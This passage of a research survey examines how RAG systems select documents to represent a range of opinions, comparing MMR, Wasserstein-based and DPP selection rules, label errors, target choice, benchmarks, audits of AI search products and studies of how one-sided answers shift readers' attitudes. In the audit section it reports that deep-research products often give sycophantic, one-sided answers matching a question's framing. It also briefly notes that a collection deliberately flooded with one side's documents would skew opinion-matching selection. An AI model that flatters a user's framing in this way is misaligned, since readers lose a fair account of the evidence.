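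The distance depends on the sentiment of all 20 reviews, including those that aren't about breakfast. An angry review of the parking can therefore take the place of a complaint about breakfast. The selection then has the target number of complaints but gives the generator little information about what guests thought of the breakfast.

Thakur and colleagues ran a useful check on the hotel data by removing the off-topic reviews first.

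| Selection from on-topic hotel reviews | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Top-k retrieval | 7.38 |
| MMR | 6.99 |
| DPP on opinion labels | 5.64 |

Filtering by subject reduced the distance for top-k retrieval by 46%. MMR then reduced it by only another 5%, so most of MMR's apparent gain on the full pool depended on off-topic reviews. The Minimizer's distance of 2.76 was still 63% below that of filtered top-k retrieval, so its advantage did not come from filtering alone.

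The same concern applies to W₁-MMR. A developer who monitored only its distance on the hotel reviews, which looks good at 4.02, would miss that only about four of the 20 reviews it selected were about the right subject.

### How judges rated the answers

To test whether these differences affected the answers, Thakur and colleagues had a language model write answers from each selection, with instructions to represent opinions proportionally and include minority views. Five other models compared each answer with one written from the top-k selection and chose the one that better represented the range of opinion. Each model compared the pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. An answer won if at least three models preferred it.

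| Selection rule | 5 documents | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16–36–104 | 12–40–104 | 3–26–127 |
| MMR | 39–8–109 | 21–9–126 | 5–12–139 |
| MMR with an opinion distance | 50–11–95 | 25–8–123 | 7–14–135 |
| DPP on opinion labels | 54–7–95 | 42–6–108 | 25–3–128 |
| W₁-MMR | 44–10–102 | 24–7–125 | 13–2–141 |
| W₁ Minimizer | 51–8–97 | 32–8–116 | 27–5–124 |
| WassRank OT | 66–28–62 | 75–28–53 | 33–3–120 |

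Each cell gives wins, losses and ties against top-k retrieval over the 156 questions. With five documents, MMR's record was not far behind the Minimizer's, even though the Minimizer matched the target much more closely in the retrieval test.

Thakur and colleagues explain that opinions on most subjects fall mainly into two or three of the seven levels. With only five places, a selection that includes each of those levels is already fairly close to the right proportions. With more places, the proportions can differ more from the right ones, and a rule without a target does nothing to correct the difference.

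With twenty documents, MMR won 5 comparisons and lost 12, so it no longer had the advantage it had with five. This does not establish that MMR made the answers worse, because a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven if the two methods were equally good. A shortage of on-topic reviews may have contributed to the result, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because W₁-MMR had nearly as few on-topic reviews for the hotels and won 13 to 2 overall.

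The researchers also repeated the judging with two narrower instructions. In one version, they told the judges the actual shares of opinion and asked which answer reflected them better. In the other, they asked which answer covered more viewpoints, including rare ones.

| Selection rule, 5 documents | Wins on proportions | Wins on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16% | 13% |
| MMR | 13% | 26% |
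| MMR with an opinion distance | 21% | 30% |
| W₁-MMR | 23% | 36% |
| W₁ Minimizer | 34% | 38% |

MMR won twice as often as random choice on coverage, but slightly less often on proportions. The paper does not report losses for this test, so the figures do not show whether MMR was better or worse than top-k retrieval on either measure. They do fit MMR's design, because avoiding repetition can bring in an opinion that top-k retrieval left out, but nothing in the rule controls how much space that opinion takes up.

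A closer match in the documents did not always improve the answers either. On the seller forums with ten documents, the Minimizer and W₁-MMR won only slightly more than half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. MMR with an opinion distance won 10 and lost 2, which was the only significant result for that collection.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these rules depend on labels from a language model. Thakur and colleagues tested how much labeling errors matter by corrupting the labels of the documents and the target together. On the hotel reviews, the Minimizer stayed closer to the target than top-k retrieval did even when half of the labels were wrong.

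Random errors are a mild test, however, because many of them cancel out. A model that consistently labels sarcasm as praise would shift the selection and the target in the same direction, so the distance between them would still look small. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' experiment made a systematic error of this kind when it labeled criticism of online voting as criticism of voting machines.

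To check the labels for systematic errors, Thakur and colleagues compared them with the star ratings from Yelp's reviewers. The two agreed on whether a review was positive, neutral or negative in 81.3% of cases. The researchers also calculated a second target for each hotel subject from the stars alone. These targets differed from the original ones by 2.88 on average. Even in the worst case, the Minimizer's selection is therefore closer to the star-based target than that of top-k retrieval, with a distance of at most 2.76 + 2.88 = 5.64 compared with at least 13.60 − 2.88 = 10.72.

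The same calculation does not establish that MMR came closer to the star-based target than top-k retrieval did. MMR's distance from the target could be as high as 8.67 + 2.88 = 11.55, which is above the minimum for top-k retrieval.

This check replaces the target but keeps the model's labels for the selected reviews, so it is only partly independent. Star ratings also cover the whole stay, so a guest who loved the hotel but hated the breakfast might give the hotel five stars. Such reviews may account for some of the disagreement between stars and labels.

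### Sentiment is not always stance

WARP's labels record whether an opinion is positive or negative, which can differ from its stance. "The fumes on the high street were unbearable before the ban" is negative in tone but supports the ban. Bestvater and Monroe argue in *Sentiment is Not Stance* that political researchers often want a document's stance on a particular target, while sentiment scores capture its overall tone. In *What you say and how you say it*, Hartland, Braun and colleagues (2025) also argue for measuring sentiment and stance separately.

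The problem is smaller for reviews, because WARP labels the sentiment towards a named subject. A negative opinion of the breakfast is close to a stance against it. The target of a complaint can still be unclear. In an example answer from O-RAG, sellers complained about being trapped in automated support but credited the forum's moderators with solving their problems. A label based on the tone of those posts could count them as criticism of the moderators.

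For the car question, a better scale would run from strong opposition to strong support for a ban. The Wasserstein formula would work on the seven-point stance scale that Draws and colleagues use, with only the step size changed. It is unknown whether WARP's results would carry over, since the experiments covered only opinions about products and services. Labelling stance on a political proposal may be harder, because the writer may never mention the proposal directly.

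A single scale also loses information. WARP assigns 0 both to reviews that praise and criticise a subject and to reviews that express no opinion. Two people who oppose a car ban, one because it goes too far and the other because it does not go far enough, would be on the same side of a scale from opposition to support. Thakur and colleagues note that handling opinions on several issues at once would need a more complex form of the method, which they did not test.

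### Who sets the target

A rule with a target can only be as representative as that target. Suppose 60% of the people who reviewed a breakfast liked it, but a survey of all guests finds that 80% did. If every opinion is either +20 or −20, a selection of three positive and two negative reviews has a distance of 0 from a target based on the reviews and 8 from one based on the survey.

By default, WARP aims to match the people who wrote the documents. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that these people are not a fair sample, because guests with strong feelings are more likely to write reviews and some groups never write any. They warn that closely matching a biased collection can give the answer false authority. A developer can supply a different target from a survey or from star ratings, but even this small choice matters, since the star-based targets differed from the original ones by an average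 of 2.88, slightly more than the Minimizer's remaining distance of 2.76.

Estimating a target from the collection takes few labels. About 50 labelled documents on a subject preserved 74% to 98% of the improvement that the full collection gave.

Matching the collection's balance of opinions is also risky when someone has deliberately filled it with documents on one side. WARP would count the added texts as public opinion and reproduce their share. The fixed quota that Yang and colleagues used is less vulnerable, because extra texts on one side do not give that side more places.

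*Sentiment Diversification with Different Biases* (Aktolga and Allan, 2013) proposed letting people who search on a controversial topic switch between different mixes of sentiment. This makes the choice of mix visible, whereas a fixed target would be hidden in the retrieval software, but it also lets people choose a mix that mostly agrees with them.

### False balance when the evidence favours one side

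Critics often object that selecting for opinion gives fringe or harmful views more attention than they deserve. Agrawal and colleagues reply that they aim to represent views in proportion to how common they are, not to give them equal space. They add that quietly filtering out views has its own drawback, because users cannot check what the system excluded.

The reply works when a poorly supported view is also rare. If 2% of documents deny a well-established finding, a proportional selection of five would normally leave them out, while a quota with equal places for each side would give them as much space as the documents that accept it. But a common view can still be wrong. Suppose nine blog posts assert that pollution rose after a car ban, and one report from the city's monitoring stations shows that it fell. A proportional selection of five would include four or five blog posts and might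 leave out the report. An equal quota would include the report but could make two blog posts seem as well supported as the measurements.

Neither rule uses the strength of the evidence, because opinion labels do not record it. This is harmless when a user asks what guests think of the breakfast. But when a user asks about pollution levels, the number of people who believe each answer is only weak evidence of which is correct. For the car question, a system could therefore choose documents about measured effects by the quality of their sources, and apply an opinion target only to the dispute over whether those effects justify a ban.

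Whether to exclude harmful content is a separate decision. Thakur and colleagues recommend a safety filter that removes excluded opinions from both the candidate pool and the target. If the filter removed them only from the pool, the target would still include places for them, and the rule would fill those places with the nearest remaining opinions on the scale.

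## Evidence from deployed products, evaluation practice and users

Selection rules that use opinion labels are still confined to research. The diversity option in existing software is usually MMR applied to embeddings, and some companies overstate what it can do.

### Promises in product documentation

Elastic offers MMR in its search engine Elasticsearch through the *Diversify retriever*. In the documentation, the company promises online shops a wider variety of products and RAG developers less redundancy in the prompt, but makes no claim about opinions. These promises match how the retriever works, since it compares document vectors and discards results that are too similar.

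The option may also do less than a developer expects. By default, it receives at most ten documents from the first search, returns up to ten and keeps them in their original order, so MMR changes nothing. In the documentation's example it returns three documents, so MMR can affect which ones are included. An opposing passage that MMR brings in would still come after any more relevant passages in the selection, which could matter if the generator gives more weight to earlier ones.

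Vectara, which sells RAG software, says in an undated announcement of its MMR feature that results with "different angles on the same question" can, with the right prompt, make summaries more comprehensive and "simultaneously reduce any inherent bias in the data". In its example, a vague question about what is happening in Argentina returns results about the presidential election, and MMR adds a report on individual voters, a clash at a sports match and a story about "El Juicio".

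These results cover more subjects, which suits a vague question. But little in the example concerns differing opinions, apart from the report on voters, and Vectara does not measure bias. MMR can reduce bias caused by repetition, as it probably did when Yang and colleagues skewed their collection, but it cannot detect an imbalance among distinct arguments.

Many RAG systems may not use MMR. Brouillette and colleagues note that LangChain and LlamaIndex both default to plain similarity search, and that neither toolkit offers guidance on when to switch to MMR.

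### Benchmarks and scores that overlook missing opinions

A developer who wanted to test the switch on a disputed question would find few suitable benchmarks. Agrawal and colleagues surveyed 36 datasets dating from 2013 to 2025. Only one, OpinioRAG, is about synthesising opinions, and it tests whether summaries of reviews match the reviews' sentiment. Two others, BERDS and the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, test retrieval of perspectives. Most of the rest compare an answer with a reference answer, check its facts or citations, or score the ranking of relevant documents.

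In some datasets, disagreement counts as a fault. Agrawal and colleagues cite RAGuard, which uses Reddit discussions as misinformation that a system should resist. This is reasonable for questions of fact, but a system tuned on such data could learn to discard the posts that someone asking about public opinion needs.

The usual scores for generated answers have a similar gap. A typical faithfulness score is

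$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{claims in the answer that the retrieved documents support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

Suppose a system retrieves five passages in favour of a car ban, and the generator writes four claims that all come from them. The answer's support score is 4/4, or 1. It also scores well on relevance, because every claim addresses the question. If the generator then adds from memory that some shopkeepers lost customers, the answer becomes fairer, but its support score falls to 4/5, or 0.8, because no retrieved document supports the new claim.

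Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a question about the qualities a start-up's chief executive needs. Their sample answer praises assertiveness and competitive drive but omits empathy and collaboration. They argue that this answer could still score very well on faithfulness and relevance, but they report no measured scores.

An answer that looks balanced can also mislead. Agrawal and colleagues asked ChatGPT what small business owners think of tax policy and received a summary with praise and complaints on several points. They point out that a reader cannot tell whether the balance came from varied sources or from an even-handed style the model learned in training.

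Researchers who evaluate search systems have begun to discuss these gaps. One group at a December 2025 workshop considered diversity and fairness in RAG, and its conclusions appear in *Report on the 1st Workshop on Beyond Relevance-Based EValuation of RAG Systems* (Sakai, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The group argued that people have less opportunity and less reason to compare documents when they read a single generated answer than when they see a page of search results, so a small bias in retrieval might have a larger effect on what they believe. The group drew this argument from earlier research, and the workshop did not test it.

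The group also objected to using old ranking scores for RAG. Many of these scores assume that a person reads from the top and stops when satisfied, but a generator usually processes everything it receives. The group called for retrieval scores that predict how diverse the answers will be, and suggested generating several answers to each question because a single answer may not be representative.

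Even here, "diversity" often means covering the different meanings of a query. The group's example is "What is SIGIR?", where "SIGIR" could be a computing society or a Russian logistics company. A test built on such queries would reward MMR for finding both organisations but would not show how it handles two opinions about one of them.

### Audits of AI search and deep-research products

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited nine public products or modes, including deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Of their 303 questions, 168 were debate questions based on the website ProCon. A language model split each answer into statements and, for the debate questions, labelled each statement as for, against or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side.

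The table gives the results for six of the nine. The second column is the average number of statements per answer multiplied by the share that were relevant, so it is approximate. It covers all 303 questions.

| Product and mode | Relevant statements per answer | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 124 | 54.7% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 24 | 63.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7 | 63.1% |
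| GPT-5 with web search | 14 | 69.7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3 | 80.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 5 | 94.8% |

The two products with the fewest relevant statements had the highest rates of one-sided answers, perhaps because a short argument has less room for both sides. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because Perplexity's ordinary search mode averaged about 19 statements, most of them relevant, and still gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the debate questions.

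Under this definition, an answer with twenty statements for a car ban and one against it would not count as one-sided, but an answer made up entirely of neutral statements would.

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. One of them is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Someone who asks this has requested reasons for one side, so a direct answer will be one-sided. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues regard such answers as sycophantic, and they show GPT-5 Deep Research giving one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. Retrieval could also contribute, since Chen and Choi found that retrievers favour the side stated in a query. The audit is good evidence that these products often support the side a question favours, but much weaker evidence of how they answer neutral questions.

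Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, used 1,000 debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights. In December 2025 they collected Google's ordinary search results, its AI Overviews (the summaries above those results) and answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found that 33.4% of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. These figures measure how often a product opens by taking a position. They cannot be compared with the rates in the table, because an answer that opens with "yes" may still present the other side further down.

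The two Google systems also relied on different sources. On the debate questions, the average overlap between their source lists was 0.10, where 1 means identical lists. Two lists of nine or ten sources with that overlap share about two sources.

Other researchers have measured whether AI products draw on a narrow range of sources. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared AI citations of news sites with the sites' traffic in up to 76 countries, using a standard index of market concentration:

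$$\mathrm{HHI}=\sum_i s_i^2$$

Here sᵢ is the percentage that goes to site i. Four sites with equal shares give an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one site has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index is 5,200, or 2.08 times as high. In the median country, citations were 1.23 times as concentrated as traffic for Grok, 1.35 times for ChatGPT and 2.08 times for Gemini.

Source concentration is a poor measure of how many opinions an answer includes, because one newspaper can publish both sides of the car debate and ten websites can all publish the same side. The queries were also general rather than about debated questions, and Carragher acknowledges that some concentration may be unavoidable because an AI answer cites only a few sources. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) adds that news citations in traditional search engines were already concentrated on a small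 number of popular outlets.

The comparison also depends on the baseline. Grossman and colleagues compared AI products with ordinary search results across all kinds of website and found that the AI products used popular sites less. The top-ranked source was among the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of ordinary searches and 40.0% of AI Overviews.

Carragher's finding about language is more relevant to viewpoints, because it shows that the language of a question can change whose account of events a product cites. In a smaller dataset, Chinese state-controlled outlets received 2.5 times as many citations in answers to Mandarin prompts as in answers to English ones. For Russian state-controlled outlets and Russian prompts, the ratio was 5.3.

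### Why the audits cannot test MMR

The auditors recorded questions, answers and cited sources, but they could not observe the candidate pool, the rule that selected passages from it or the full instructions to the generator. The same one-sided answer could result from top-k retrieval with no diversity step, from MMR dropping a rebuttal, or from the generator ignoring half of a balanced selection.

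Some causes of limited viewpoint diversity arise before a system applies any ranking rule. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, CNN and Reuters. All of them had blocked the software that Google uses to collect pages for Gemini's answers.

Only the company that runs a product can compare its answers with MMR on and off. Outsiders can run the same comparison on an open toolkit, as academic experiments do, but the result would apply to that toolkit and its settings rather than to ChatGPT or Gemini.

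### How one-sided answers affect readers

One-sided answers matter more if they change what people think. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. For about four fifths of the participants, the page also had a 100-word AI summary. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

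Compared with people who saw no summary, readers of the benefit summaries rated the subject 0.375 points higher on a six-point scale, and readers of the harm summaries rated it 0.398 points lower. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the harm summaries clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported.

Because the documents were balanced and in plain view, this result shows that a balanced selection does not fully protect the reader when a generator writes a one-sided answer. However, the setting was artificial. Participants could not click on the results, the web addresses were fictitious, and half of the participants finished within about four and a half minutes.

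The second experiment in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) is a closer match to RAG. In it, 223 people used a chat-based search system to research a controversial topic. Some used a neutral system. For others, the researchers removed either the documents that opposed the user's existing view or those that shared it, and instructed the generator to favor the remaining side.

| System | Share of queries for the user's view, minus share against | Share of essay arguments for the user's view, minus share against | Change of attitude towards that view |
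|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 42.9% | 51.7% | 0.27 |
| Neutral | 15.6% | 34.8% | 0.00 |
| Disagreed with the user | 12.3% | 15.6% | 0.08 |

People who used the agreeing system asked questions that leaned further towards their own side. Since retrievers tend to favour the side stated in a query, this could start a loop in which slanted answers lead to slanted questions, which retrieve more slanted documents. MMR would have to counteract that slant in every query. Users of the agreeing system did not rate it as significantly more biased than users of the neutral one rated theirs, and participants as a whole clicked on an average of fewer than one source per session. The difference in attitude change between the two systems narrowly missed statistical significance.

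The experiment changed the documents and the instructions together, so it cannot show how much the documents contributed. MMR changes only the documents, and usually only some of them.

Studies of chatbots without retrieval are less relevant still, because the researchers instructed the models to argue or gave them a deliberate bias:

- In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants moved towards a model's bias even when it conflicted with their party's usual position.
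- In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), with 83 participants, 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot.
- *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) also found shifts in attitude among 336 participants, but its analysis of their conversations with the chatbots suggested that people with more extreme views could become entrenched.

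None of these experiments compared readers of answers based on MMR with readers of answers based on top-k retrieval. MMR's effect on attitudes would probably be small on average. On the collection skewed towards support, Yang and colleagues found that MMR lowered the stance score from 0.373 to 0.197. If each supporting or opposing answer moved its reader by 0.39 points, as the summaries in the experiment by Xu and colleagues did, and neutral answers had no effect, MMR would reduce the average shift by 0.176 × 0.39, or about 0.07 points. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 7,500 people in each group.

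A change in what readers believe about other people's opinions might be easier to detect. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, cites earlier work in which AI summaries of online discussions changed how readers perceived the majority opinion and the balance of the debate. For the car question, researchers could ask readers to estimate the share of residents who support the ban, then compare the estimates with the actual share.
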